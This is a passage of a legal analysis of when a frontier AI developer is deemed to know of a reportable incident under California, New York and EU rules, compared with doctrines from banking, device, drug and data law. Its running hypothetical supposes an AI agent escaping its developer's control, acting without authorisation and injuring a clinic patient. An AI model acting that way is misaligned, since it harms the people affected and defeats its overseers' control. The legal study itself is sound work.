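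Much of this reasoning also applies to frontier developers. The state laws are likewise meant to get information to an authority quickly, and they would fail if a developer counted as knowing about an incident only once its board knew. The nearest equivalent to Koo is whoever the developer has authorised to find and handle incidents, which certainly includes the incident lead and probably the on-call staff.

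*Meridian* is only a partial match, because Koo made the purchase himself and knew everything about it. Nobody at the developer arranged the AI agent's escape, and the people who first see evidence of it may understand very little of what happened. Lord Hoffmann warned against treating every authorised employee's knowledge as the company's for every purpose. *Meridian* doesn't bind American or EU courts, but it would help a California judge who accepted that section 2332 doesn't cover the state's claims and still had to decide whose knowledge counts.

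### The European position

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held in *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023) that a regulator can fine a company even if its management did not know about the infringement. The case concerned a €14.5 million GDPR fine against a German property company for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. German law made it hard to fine a company without first tracing the infringement to an identified person.

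Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) explains that the court set that requirement aside for GDPR fines. A company is liable for the conduct of its representatives and of anyone else acting on its behalf in the course of its business, whether or not its managers knew what was happening. The infringement must still be intentional or negligent. According to SCL's *CJEU considers when an administrative fine can be imposed under the GDPR*, this condition is met if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules.

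Fines under the AI Act also require intention or negligence, so the AI Office would probably take the same approach. A developer that reported late would gain little by showing that its directors didn't know about the incident. But *Deutsche Wohnen* was about how long a company kept data, not about a reporting deadline, and it doesn't settle when a company becomes aware of an incident.

German private law comes closer to that question. In a 1996 judgment about contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice held that an organisation must arrange its affairs so that information reaches the people who need it. Staff must pass on information that colleagues will foreseeably need, and ask for information they need themselves. If the organisation doesn't arrange this, the law can treat it as knowing what a properly organised one would have known. The rule is meant to ensure that someone who deals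 with a large organisation is no worse off than someone who deals with a single person.

The duty covers only information whose importance staff could recognise when they received it. A properly organised developer would have sent the clinic's complaint to its safety team on 9 March, and the team would have asked who had seen anything unusual in the logs. It is much less clear that anyone should have circulated the log entries on 3 March.

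German courts have limited the duty. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice refused to use similar reasoning to establish that a company had deliberately harmed someone. The AI Office wouldn't have to apply the German rule, since words in EU legislation normally have the same meaning across the Union. But the rule resembles the Irish regulator's reasoning that Twitter couldn't rely on its own failure to pass on a warning.

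### Four people in the clinic example

Suppose the developer in the clinic example also pays an outside security firm to study the AI agent's logs. On 10 March an analyst at the firm reads a news story about the clinic, matches it to the logs, and realises that the agent escaped the developer's control and caused the injury. The analyst doesn't tell the developer until 12 March.

| Does this person's knowledge count? | *Restatement* | California | New York | *Meridian* | EU and Germany |
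| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer, 3 March | Yes, if the agent's behaviour is part of the job | Probably | Yes | Doubtful, unless the job includes finding incidents | Possibly, but the importance of the logs was unclear |
| On-call reviewer, 5 March | Yes | Yes, if a careful reviewer would have passed the alert on | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Support worker, 9 March | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
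| Outside analyst, 10 March | Doubtful | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |

Neither the engineer nor the reviewer had any sign of an injury, so their knowledge can't start California's or New York's reporting period, even if all of it counts as the company's. It could, however, start the EU Code of Practice's five-day period.

The support worker's knowledge matters most. Every rule, including *Meridian*, probably counts it as the company's, because an injured outsider may have no other practical way to reach the company. That knowledge alone would start the American reporting periods on 9 March only if the complaint showed the loss of control as well as the injury. Otherwise, the law would also have to combine it with the engineer's knowledge.

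Under agency law, a formal notice also binds a company once it reaches someone with authority to receive it, even if that person never passes it on. A letter from the clinic claiming compensation might qualify as a formal notice, and a support desk plainly has authority to receive complaints. But the rule protects the sender's rights, so it would help the clinic more than the state.

Only the analyst understood the whole incident before the incident lead did. If the analyst's knowledge counts as the developer's, the California report is due on 25 March instead of 27 March, and the New York report on 13 March instead of 15 March. Under *RSB*, that knowledge probably doesn't count in California, because the analyst advises the developer and doesn't represent it to anyone else.

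That result would let a developer delay its deadlines by hiring outsiders to watch its models. Its ability to do so is limited, because a contractor that answers customers' complaints does represent the developer and is probably its agent. A large developer also can't use a contract to escape its published safety framework. As in DeMott's example of the uninspected building, a company that hires someone to perform its duty remains liable if that person doesn't perform it. *Meridian* would deal with the problem more directly, by attributing to the developer the knowledge of whoever had taken over the job of finding incidents.

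### Whether the rule is fair to large companies

The main objection to imputation is that it punishes large companies for things that junior staff noticed but only half understood. A developer with thousands of employees has thousands of people whose knowledge might count, and hiring more people to monitor its models adds to that number. The rule also applies regardless of fault, and DeMott accepts that it can seem unfair to a company that has taken all reasonable care in choosing and supervising its staff.

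Imputation attributes to the company only what the employee understood and what the employee should have inferred from the facts at hand, so part of the objection rests on a misunderstanding. If an engineer saw odd log entries and reasonably made nothing of them, the company is in the same position. The danger is that a judge who already knows what the entries meant will apply the rule with hindsight.

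Defenders of the rule add that the company is best placed to prevent the problem, because it chooses its employees, trains them, and decides what they must report and to whom. Dalley argues more generally in *A Theory of Agency Law* that those who benefit from acting through others shouldn't escape the consequences. A frontier developer can't run a model for millions of customers without support staff, so it is reasonable for the developer to bear the risk that one of them mishandles a complaint.

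Never counting junior employees' knowledge could also be worse, because managers would have a reason to keep bad news at the lower levels, and an outsider could rarely prove that they had done so on purpose. DeMott thinks this concern is at least as strong for organisations as for individuals. A rule that excused careful companies would be fairer in some cases, but courts would have to examine each company's internal reporting system before they could set a date.

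These replies are more convincing in the support worker's case than in the engineer's. The clinic's complaint was clear, it arrived through the developer's own channel, and the developer could have trained its staff to recognise it. The log entries were ambiguous, and treating every such entry as company knowledge would make 72-hour deadlines very hard to meet. California's test depends on what a careful employee would have passed on, so it accounts for this difference better than New York's presumption does.

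A court can also address unfairness by imposing a smaller penalty. Under SB 53 the amount depends on how severe the violation is, so a judge could rule that a report was three days late and impose very little. The *Deutsche Wohnen* case ended somewhat similarly. Lauwereys (2026) reported in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* that a Berlin court upheld the fine in June 2026 but cut it from €14.5 million to €900,000, citing the company's cooperation and its work on a compliant system.

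## Scattered knowledge and knowledge a company avoided

Imputation attributes each employee's knowledge to the company separately. It doesn't settle whether the company also knows what the engineer and the support agent would have understood if they had combined what they knew.

In the clinic example, the engineer has known since 3 March that the AI agent was acting without authorisation, and the support agent learns on 9 March that a patient was injured. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes injury or death, so the reporting clock depends on both facts and the causal link between them. If the clinic's complaint is too vague to reveal the loss of control by itself, nobody at the company knows both facts until the incident lead connects them on 12 March.

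If the law combines the two employees' knowledge, the California report is due on 24 March and the New York report on 12 March. If it doesn't, each is due three days later. A related problem arises when no employee knows a fact, because the company never looked for it or deliberately avoided finding it.

### A bank that failed to file reports

Collective knowledge is the disputed idea that a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know. Its best-known American authority is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the bank's conviction for 31 failures to report large cash withdrawals. Banks had 15 days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000.

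The customer, James McDonough, visited the same branch several times a month. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

Failing to report was a crime only if the failure was wilful, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew it had to report withdrawals like these. The trial judge told the jury it could find that knowledge if a single employee had learned of the requirement at work, or if several employees each knew part of it. The judge said that if employee A knew one facet, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all".

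The bank objected that this let the jury convict it for poor internal communication. The appeals court disagreed and called the instruction "not only proper but necessary". It reasoned that large companies divide their work and information into small parts, and that a company can't plead innocence by arguing that no single employee had enough of the information to understand it.

The decision supports collective knowledge less than that phrase suggests. The jury could add together what employees knew about the reporting rule, but it didn't need to combine their knowledge of the withdrawals, since each teller saw the whole transaction. It may not have needed to combine their knowledge of the rule either. A former teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer". But the jury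 acquitted Murphy of aiding the bank's offence, so it may have doubted that testimony and relied on the sum of what the staff knew.

To convict the bank, the jury had to find knowledge and also either that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. There was plenty of separate evidence of indifference. Staff thought McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reports. A memo of May 1983 had told head tellers and branch managers to report multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. In August 1984 law-enforcement officers told the branch that his withdrawals were reportable. The bank had about a week left to report the latest one, but filed nothing.

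### Courts that refuse to add knowledge together

The most detailed criticism is in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010). Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. Its contract prohibited conflicts of interest and required it to immediately disclose any it discovered. SAIC was also working for two companies involved in a project to recycle such material. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment, and won a judgment of about $6.5 million.

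The trial judge had told the jury to treat everything SAIC's employees knew as "combined into one collective pool of information". The appeals court ordered a new trial on the false claims because of that instruction. The instruction allowed the jury to find that SAIC knowingly submitted false claims even if no single employee knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Borrowing a phrase from an earlier case, the court objected to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge".

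The D.C. Circuit gave two reasons for not following *Bank of New England*. First, prosecutors in that case still had to prove that particular employees had a wrongful intent. Second, the False Claims Act already covers companies that keep information in separate compartments, because its definition of "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. If a contractor's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff can use that structure to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

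This second reason applies less clearly to AI reporting because the reporting clauses of SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar definition. A court that refused to combine what different employees knew would therefore have no obvious substitute. It might conclude that the legislature left a gap, or find collective knowledge more necessary than the D.C. Circuit did.

Courts in securities-fraud cases are usually strict too. In *Southland Securities Corporation v. INSpire Insurance Solutions Inc* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked for a guilty state of mind in the officials who made or approved a false statement, not in the company's workforce as a whole. *Another decision on group fraud allegations in a securities fraud case* (2004), a post on a lawyer's blog, calls this the normal rule but complains that two trial courts had recently weakened it. In SIFMA's brief in *Teamsters Local 445 v.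 Dynex Capital*, three business groups argued on policy grounds that collective knowledge would bring back "corporate negligence liability" under a law meant for fraud. Their members are often the defendants in such cases, but the D.C. Circuit had much the same worry.

The strict rule can also let a dishonest company escape liability. *Riding the Fence on Collective Scienter* describes a chief executive who knows the truth, makes no public statements, and deliberately lets the public relations department issue false ones. The company isn't liable if one person has to know the truth, intend the fraud and make the statement. That is a good reason not to require the person who knows the truth to be the one who makes the statement. It is a weaker reason to accept collective knowledge, because the chief executive knows everything, whereas nobody at the clinic's developer did until 12 March.

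### The argument for 9 March, step by step

The case for starting the clinic developer's clock on 9 March runs as follows:

1. What employees learn in their work counts as known by the company.
2. By 9 March the company therefore knows about both the agent's unauthorised actions and the patient's injury.
3. A person who knew both would have understood that the agent caused the injury.
4. A company that divides information among its employees should bear the risk that nobody puts it together.
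5. The company therefore counts as having understood, on 9 March, that the agent caused the injury.

Courts widely accept that employees' knowledge counts as the company's. Critics object to combining what different employees know, because two people who have never met can't compare their facts the way one person who knew both could. Saying the company "knows both" may be shorthand for two people knowing one fact each. Defenders can answer that a company's knowledge is always shorthand for what its people know, even when it comes from one employee.

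Whether a single person would have made the connection depends on what the logs show. If they include the name of the clinic's network, almost anyone who read both the logs and the complaint would have made it. If they show only an unfamiliar server address, someone would have had to trace the address first, and nobody had done so by 9 March. Collective knowledge combines only the facts that employees already have, so it would not include what a trace would have revealed.

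Time also matters. It is reasonable to treat a company as still knowing what an engineer noticed six days earlier. If the engineer had seen the logs in September and left in December, it would be much less reasonable to combine that observation with a complaint in March.

The claim about who should bear the risk is a judgement about fairness, and it is the main point on which the First Circuit and the D.C. Circuit disagree. The First Circuit worried that companies would escape responsibility by dividing information up, while the D.C. Circuit worried about treating a communication failure as fraud. Both concerns are reasonable, and which should prevail depends on what the law is meant to establish about the company.

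### Whether a reporting clock needs a guilty mind

The objections to collective knowledge are strongest when a law requires guilty intent. Fraud involves deceiving someone, and two employees who each believe something innocent don't become deceivers just because they work for the same company. In *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), the D.C. Circuit said that a company can be responsible for its employees' negligent acts, but that a court can't combine those acts into a wrongful corporate intent.

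A reporting deadline can start to run without guilty intent. Neither California's reporting clause nor New York's mentions wilfulness or bad faith, and the developer's knowledge serves to set the date the reporting period begins. A developer that misses the deadline through internal confusion has still breached its duty, though the confusion may reduce the penalty.

*Science Applications* slightly supports this distinction. The court ordered a new trial on the false claims but upheld a separate $78 verdict that SAIC had broken its contract, including its duty to disclose conflicts. The government didn't have to prove deceit on the contract claim. But the court didn't discuss whose knowledge would amount to SAIC "discovering" a conflict, so the decision shows only that a disclosure duty and a fraud claim can have different outcomes on the same facts.

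The court in *Bank of New England* also didn't have to decide whether scattered knowledge can start a reporting period. The bank's 15 days ran from each withdrawal, regardless of what anyone knew about it. Employees' knowledge determined whether the bank had committed a crime, not when the report was due.

The critics still have a point about fairness, because a company can't meet a deadline when nobody there realises it has begun. If New York's 72 hours start on 9 March, they end on the day the incident lead first connects the two facts, and a large developer could owe a penalty. A court could give the developer more time by starting the 72 hours when a competent company would have connected them, perhaps a day or two after the complaint. That would be fairer, but it would apply a different doctrine, based on what the developer should have known.

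### Constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because they would have learned it with reasonable care. The US Supreme Court's definition in *Intel v. Sulyma* (2020), as quoted in Shearman & Sterling's *US Supreme Court Holds Plaintiffs Need Actual Knowledge*, covers anyone who "fails to learn something that a reasonably diligent person would have learned". Actual knowledge requires that the person "in fact be aware" of the information. In that case, a pension-plan member had received documents about the plan's investments but didn't remember reading them. The Court held that receiving them didn't necessarily give him actual knowledge.

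The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must personally have thought it highly probable that a fact was true and must have taken "deliberate actions to avoid learning" of it.

Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, copied a French company's deep fryer to sell to an American retailer. The fryer it copied was bought in Hong Kong and had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but didn't say that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed the French company's patent and gave a favourable opinion. The Court could see no reason for Pentalpha to withhold this information except to be able to deny knowledge later, and it held that the jury could reasonably have found wilful blindness.

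The Court distinguished wilful blindness from negligence and recklessness. A negligent person should have known of a risk but didn't, while a reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. The lower court had required only that Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it required neither a belief in a high probability nor active steps to avoid the truth. A manager who leaves the clinic's complaint unopened because of a heavy workload is at most negligent or reckless, but one who expects the complaint to confirm an injury and orders support staff to delete it unread is wilfully blind.

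Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness isn't knowledge because a person can think something highly probable and still conclude that it isn't true. In his view, if a legislature requires knowledge, judges shouldn't substitute another state of mind they consider equally blameworthy. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always equally blameworthy, since people may have acceptable reasons for not finding something out.

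Most judges would probably follow the majority. The Court first applied this criminal-law doctrine to a civil patent dispute in *Global-Tech*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, so the doctrine isn't confined to crimes. Shnitser points out that the Court defined actual knowledge strictly in *Sulyma* but still left defendants free to argue that wilful blindness helps to prove it. California and New York courts don't have to follow either case when they interpret their own states' reporting laws, so a judge who found Kennedy persuasive could refuse to follow the majority.

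Applying the test to a company again raises the problem of knowledge scattered among employees. Suppose an engineer believes that an incident has probably happened, and an executive who has heard nothing about it cancels the investigation to save money. Neither is wilfully blind. Combining the engineer's belief with the executive's decision would attribute to the company a guilty state of mind that neither person had, which is what the D.C. Circuit objected to.

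### Three developers without the facts

Suppose first that the clinic's developer never built any monitoring. No engineer sees the unauthorised actions on 3 March, and the first sign of a safety problem is the complaint on 9 March. The developer isn't wilfully blind, because nobody there believed that an incident had probably happened. This holds even if executives rejected monitoring because they expected it to reveal awkward facts, since expecting trouble in general is different from believing that a particular agent has injured a particular patient.

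Constructive knowledge fits this developer better, since a diligent company would have been watching its agents. But it is hard to say how early such a company would have known. It would have found the unauthorised actions in its logs by about 3 March, and it would have learned of the injury only by contacting the clinic.

New York deals with missing monitoring more directly by making large developers follow a published safety framework, as California does. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the framework to cover how the developer identifies incidents and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its oversight. A large developer with no monitoring would struggle to comply, no matter when its reporting clock started. Every frontier developer that releases a new model must also publish a way for people to contact it, so the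 clinic should be able to complain even to a small developer.

A developer that had monitoring and switched it off is harder to judge, because much depends on the reason. If it did so in January to save computing costs, it is in much the same position as the company that never built any. But if a manager sees the alert on 5 March, thinks the agent has probably broken into someone else's network, and turns off the logging so that nobody can confirm it, that meets both parts of the *Global-Tech* test, at least for the break-in.

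The manager's conduct doesn't meet the requirements for wilful blindness about the injury. Wilful blindness covers only a fact that the person believed probable and avoided confirming, and a manager who suspects a break-in may have no idea that anyone was hurt. In California and New York, the clock would therefore not start until the complaint, unless the manager also thought an injury probable. Under the EU Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which may not require an injury, the manager's conduct might be enough to start the clock on 5 March.

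There would rarely be direct proof of the manager's reason, so a court would look at the timing, whether the company had switched off monitoring before, and what the manager told colleagues. Hiding facts from the company's own lawyers would be especially damaging. A developer that asked counsel whether it had to report the agent's behaviour, but left out the clinic's complaint, would look a lot like Pentalpha.

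A manager at the third developer tells staff to raise safety concerns only in person and never in writing. The engineer still knows about the unauthorised actions and the support agent still knows about the injury, so under ordinary imputation the company knows both facts. The instruction mainly makes it harder to prove when they learned them.

But the instruction can also keep facts apart, because an incident lead can't match a complaint to an alert if nobody recorded either one. The First Circuit's reason for adding knowledge together is most persuasive here, because the company caused the separation. If the manager gave the instruction to avoid confirming a probable incident, it would also be evidence of wilful blindness.

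Such an instruction can have innocent reasons. Lawyers often warn engineers not to write down guesses about fault, since a guess can mislead a court years later. Employees can also apply the warning more broadly than anyone intended. Anton Valukas, the lawyer who investigated the ignition-switch failures for General Motors' board in 2014, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. A court would have difficulty finding deliberate avoidance in a habit like that, though the habit could keep facts apart just as effectively as deliberate avoidance would.

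### Which triggers leave room for these doctrines

| Trigger | Adding employees' knowledge together | Constructive knowledge | Wilful blindness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Discovering" (California) | Doubtful | Possible, by analogy with time limits on lawsuits | Probably |
| "Learning facts sufficient" (New York and Illinois) | The best fit | Probably not | Probably |
| "Becoming aware" (EU) | Possible | Partly | Probably, though rarely needed |
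| "A determination" (New York) | No | No | Doubtful |

In ordinary English, a discovery requires someone to realise something. On 9 March nobody at the clinic's developer had realised anything, so "discovering" is a poor fit for collective knowledge. The argument for constructive knowledge is stronger because California's fraud cases on "discovery" support it, but the factual reading of SB 53, which gives a date of 12 March, remains more likely.

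New York's wording best supports combining what different employees know. It doesn't require anyone to have formed the reasonable belief, so the duty can begin even if no employee connected the facts. If the logs and the complaint plainly matched, a court could find that the developer had learned enough by 9 March. The developer's best answer is that only a person can hold a belief, so the facts can't establish one until a single person knows them all. This argument is plausible, but the legislature did not write in a requirement that an employee form the belief, although it could have.

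The same wording leaves little room for constructive knowledge, because it doesn't cover facts that a developer should have learned but didn't. A New York developer that didn't look for incidents is therefore less exposed to the reporting deadline than one whose staff looked but didn't share what they found, an odd result for a law meant to encourage vigilance.

European regulators have less need for these American categories. The data-protection guidance on neglected warnings and the *Twitter* decision both come close to constructive knowledge, but both start from a warning that somebody received. They would therefore apply more easily to the developer that kept its engineer and its support agent apart than to the one that never built monitoring. AI regulators may not go as far as data-protection regulators have.

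A determination is a decision, so a company hasn't made one merely because two employees each know half of the facts, or because it avoided the evidence. A court could hold, as US vehicle-safety regulators do, that the reporting period starts when the company *should* have decided. But in New York it has little reason to read "determination" that broadly when it can apply the reasonable-belief test instead.

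## Reporting laws that say whose knowledge starts the clock

Unlike the AI laws, older reporting rules often include a deeming provision, a clause that states when, and through whom, the law treats a company as knowing something. Such clauses appear in rules on leaked patient records, faulty medical devices, dangerous consumer goods, drug side effects, defective nuclear components and news that could move a share price.

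The last column of the table shows how each regime would apply to the clinic example if the regime covered the AI agent and the incident were otherwise reportable. Days are calendar days unless marked as working days.

| Regime | Whose knowledge counts | What they must know | Time for internal travel | Time to report | Clinic report due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US health-data breaches | Any workforce member or agent, except the person who committed the breach | That a breach occurred, or enough to find out with reasonable diligence | None | Without unreasonable delay, 60 days at most | 8 May |
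| US medical devices, ordinary report | Any employee | Facts reasonably suggesting that the device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | None | 30 days | 8 April |
| US medical devices, urgent report | A supervisor of technical, scientific or regulatory staff, or someone who handles adverse events | That the event calls for action to prevent substantial harm to public health | None | 5 working days | 19 March |
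| US consumer products | An employee able to appreciate the information's significance | Facts reasonably supporting the conclusion that the product is dangerous | 5 working days, plus up to 10 to investigate | 24 hours | 15 March |
| EU drug safety | Any staff member or contractor | A reporter, a patient, a drug and a suspected reaction | None | 15 days for serious cases | 24 March |
| US nuclear components | A director or responsible officer | Information reasonably indicating a defect | 60 days to evaluate, then 5 working days | 2 days, with a written report in 30 | 25 March |
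| Australian listed companies | An officer, including what the officer ought to know | Enough to see that the news would affect the share price | A reasonable time, with no fixed number of days | Immediately | Between 10 and 12 March |

### Any employee, or someone more senior

US regulations require a medical-device manufacturer to report within 30 days of receiving information "from any source" that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer becomes aware of such an event when any of its employees does. The trade magazine MD+DI points out that the clock can therefore start before the company's regulatory department learns of the event.

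In the clinic example, this clock starts when the support agent reads the complaint on 9 March, and the report is due on 8 April. The clock starts even if the agent has no technical knowledge and no authority to declare an incident.

The same regulations require a faster report, within five working days, when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Under eCFR's *In which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*, a company may learn this from any information, including an analysis of trends. For this report, an employee's knowledge counts only if they supervise people with regulatory, scientific or technical responsibilities, or if their duties include collecting and reporting adverse events. The only exception is when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for five-day reports in writing, and then any employee's knowledge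 counts again.

The difference between the two device deadlines is sensible. Almost anyone can recognise that a patient was hurt, so the ordinary one-month deadline runs from when anyone learns of the injury. Recognising a danger to the wider public takes judgement, so the urgent one-week deadline runs from when someone likely to have that judgement learns of the danger. The clinic's support agent might qualify as someone who collects adverse events, but one complaint wouldn't show a risk to other hospitals. The incident lead could probably see that risk on Friday 12 March, which makes the urgent report due on 19 March.

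European drug-safety rules extend the ordinary device approach to contractors. Under Section VI.B.7 of the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, day zero is the day on which any of a drug company's personnel, including its sales representatives and contractors, has the minimum facts for a valid report, even if that day is a Sunday. The company then has 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one, according to the trade website Pharmanow.

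A rule like this would settle whether the clock starts once the outside security analyst understands the clinic incident, even if the developer doesn't yet. Under California law, the developer could argue that the analyst isn't its agent, but a drug company couldn't argue that about a contractor who receives safety reports on its behalf.

Health-data law also counts what some outsiders know. Under eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a hospital or other covered organisation is treated as knowing what any "workforce member or agent" knows. The workforce includes volunteers and trainees. The federal common law of agency determines whether a contractor is an agent, so the hardest cases still depend on the kind of law this rule otherwise replaces.

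Whose knowledge starts the clock can shift the deadline for telling patients by two months. A contractor that handles patient data has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the hospital. If the contractor is the hospital's agent, the hospital's 60 days to tell patients also start when the contractor discovers the breach. Otherwise, they normally start when the hospital learns of it, so patients may wait 120 days to hear.

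Under the health-data rule, the knowledge of the person who committed the breach doesn't count. A nurse who reads a celebrity's file out of curiosity knows about the breach at once, but the hospital's clock starts only when a colleague finds out or should have. The result is similar under agency law for an AI engineer who steals model weights, but only after an argument about whether the engineer had abandoned the company's interests.

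At the other extreme, nuclear law places the duty to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on an individual director or responsible officer, according to eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*. A director who knowingly and consciously fails to notify can personally owe a civil penalty. It would be harsh to penalise a director for something only a technician knew. But the final clock then depends on information reaching a director or responsible officer, and the regulations contain many provisions meant to get it there.

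### How much that person has to know

Most of these regimes also lower the amount of knowledge needed to start the clock, because counting many people's knowledge does little for prompt reporting if the clock starts only when one of them understands the whole incident.

The drug-safety test is the simplest, because a valid report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Nobody has to establish that the drug caused the reaction. In the clinic's complaint, the clinic is the reporter, its patient is the patient, the AI agent corresponds to the drug and the injury corresponds to the reaction. Under this test, day zero is 9 March and the report is due on 24 March, even if the complaint doesn't establish whether the agent had escaped its developer's control.

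The device test is similar but also covers some events in which nobody was hurt. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again. If the logs that the engineer read on 3 March showed the agent interfering with a clinic's systems, they might be enough to meet that test without a complaint. The report would then be due on 2 April, six days earlier than if the clock started with the complaint.

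Under the health-data rule, an organisation also discovers a breach on the first day it would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, which reproduces the US health department's commentary, defines that diligence as the care and prudence expected of someone trying to satisfy a legal requirement in similar circumstances. A diligent support agent would have asked engineering about the complaint on 9 March and probably had an answer within a day. The developer therefore discovers the incident on 9 March or just after, and a 60-day deadline counted from 9 March falls on 8 May.

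The date could arguably be earlier, because a diligent engineer might have traced the odd log entries to the clinic and telephoned it before 9 March. The 8 May deadline applies only to telling the patient. For a breach affecting fewer than 500 people, notice to the department can wait until 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

Health-data law also leaves less room to argue about whether an incident legally counts as a breach. An improper disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows, through a risk assessment, a low probability that the data was compromised. In a dispute over a late notice, the organisation must prove that it gave every notice on time or that no breach occurred. Sentara Hospitals in Virginia sent 577 patients' information to wrong addresses but reported a breach affecting only eight of them, because it mistakenly believed that a disclosure without medical details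 wasn't a breach. Its mistake didn't prevent enforcement, and it paid $2.175 million to settle the case in 2019.

Most of these clauses still require one person who knows enough, so they don't directly adopt collective knowledge. The consumer-product rule comes closest. Under section 1115.11 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a firm as knowing what a reasonable person would know in the firm's circumstances, including what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. A firm that received both the complaint and the logs could hardly argue that it lacked knowledge because different departments held them. CustomsMobile's *Imputed knowledge* confirms that the wording was still in force in February 2026.

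### Time for the news to travel

The consumer-product rules are unusual in putting a number on internal delay. A manufacturer, distributor or retailer must report a dangerous product "immediately", which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports that conclusion. But the information may arrive at a shop counter or a call centre, so the Commission allows time before the 24 hours start:

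1. An employee "capable of appreciating the significance of the information" receives it.
2. The information ordinarily has up to five working days to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting.
3. The firm may investigate for up to ten working days, or longer if it can show that it needs to.
4. The firm reports within 24 hours.

If the clinic's complaint starts this process on Tuesday 9 March, the news must reach the responsible person by 16 March, the investigation must end by 30 March, and the report is due on 31 March. The rule also covers hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone, so the engineer's log entries could start the process on 3 March, and the report would then be due on 25 March.

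These are maximum periods, and a firm that learns enough sooner must report sooner. The incident lead, who has authority to declare an incident, connects the evidence on Friday 12 March. That starts the 24 hours, which end on Monday 15 March because weekends don't count, so the developer couldn't use the rest of its investigation period. At the end of the ten days, the Commission treats the firm as having considered everything a diligent investigation would have found, so a firm gains nothing by investigating slowly.

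Nuclear law sets separate deadlines for evaluating a problem, telling a director and telling the regulator. eCFR's *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* gives a company 60 days from discovery to decide whether a departure from technical requirements could create a substantial safety hazard. The company must tell a director or responsible officer within five working days of finishing that evaluation, and the regulator must be notified within two days after that. A written report is due within 30 days after the director learns of the defect. A parallel rule in eCFR sets the same two-day deadline for companies with permits to build reactors.

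"Discovery" here means "the completion of the documentation first identifying the existence of a deviation". The document makes the date easy to prove, but the date is also easy to postpone, because an engineer can understand a problem for weeks before finishing the paperwork. The definition doesn't prevent this delay, but the companies' duty to adopt procedures and evaluate problems as soon as practicable limits it.

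Suppose the incident lead completes the first written record on 12 March and the evaluation ends on 16 March, when counsel reaches a conclusion. The developer must tell a director by 23 March and notify the regulator by 25 March. If it used all the time available, it would finish its evaluation on 11 May, tell a director by 18 May and notify the regulator by 20 May. If it couldn't finish by 11 May, it would have to send the regulator an interim report that day. And if a director learned enough on 12 March to recognise the defect, the duty to notify would arise before the formal evaluation was finished.

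Listing Rule 3.1 of Australia's stock exchange, the ASX, requires a listed company to disclose market-sensitive information immediately once it is aware of it. ASX's *Continuous Disclosure* explains that a company is aware as soon as one of its officers (a director, company secretary or senior manager) has learned the information through their work, or "ought reasonably" to have learned it.

Under the words "ought reasonably", a company counts as aware if anyone in it knows something so significant that an officer should have heard it. ASX reasons that a company could otherwise delay disclosure by not telling its officers. The same worry led the Privy Council in *Meridian* to look below the board for the company's knowledge.

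Information often arrives gradually, and ASX accepts that a company may need more facts or expert advice before it can judge how important it is. The law firm HSF Kramer reports in *ASX's new continuous disclosure guidance on data breaches* (2024) that the exchange applies this to the early stages of a cyber incident, when information may be too uncertain to disclose. The company must still make its enquiries within a reasonable time, and an officer's convenient opinion that it needs more facts is no defence if it already has enough.

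The clinic's complaint should have reached a senior manager by about 10 March, and a prompt enquiry would have connected it to the logs by 12 March at the latest. Disclosure would then be due immediately. ASX's guidance describes a company that announced worsening loan losses at 7:14 pm, together with a share sale, although the Australian regulator said it was aware of them by 3 pm. The exchange thought the real fault was holding the news back to coincide with the sale. The comparison concerns only timing, because one patient's injury might not affect a large developer's share price.

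### When the right person had not been told

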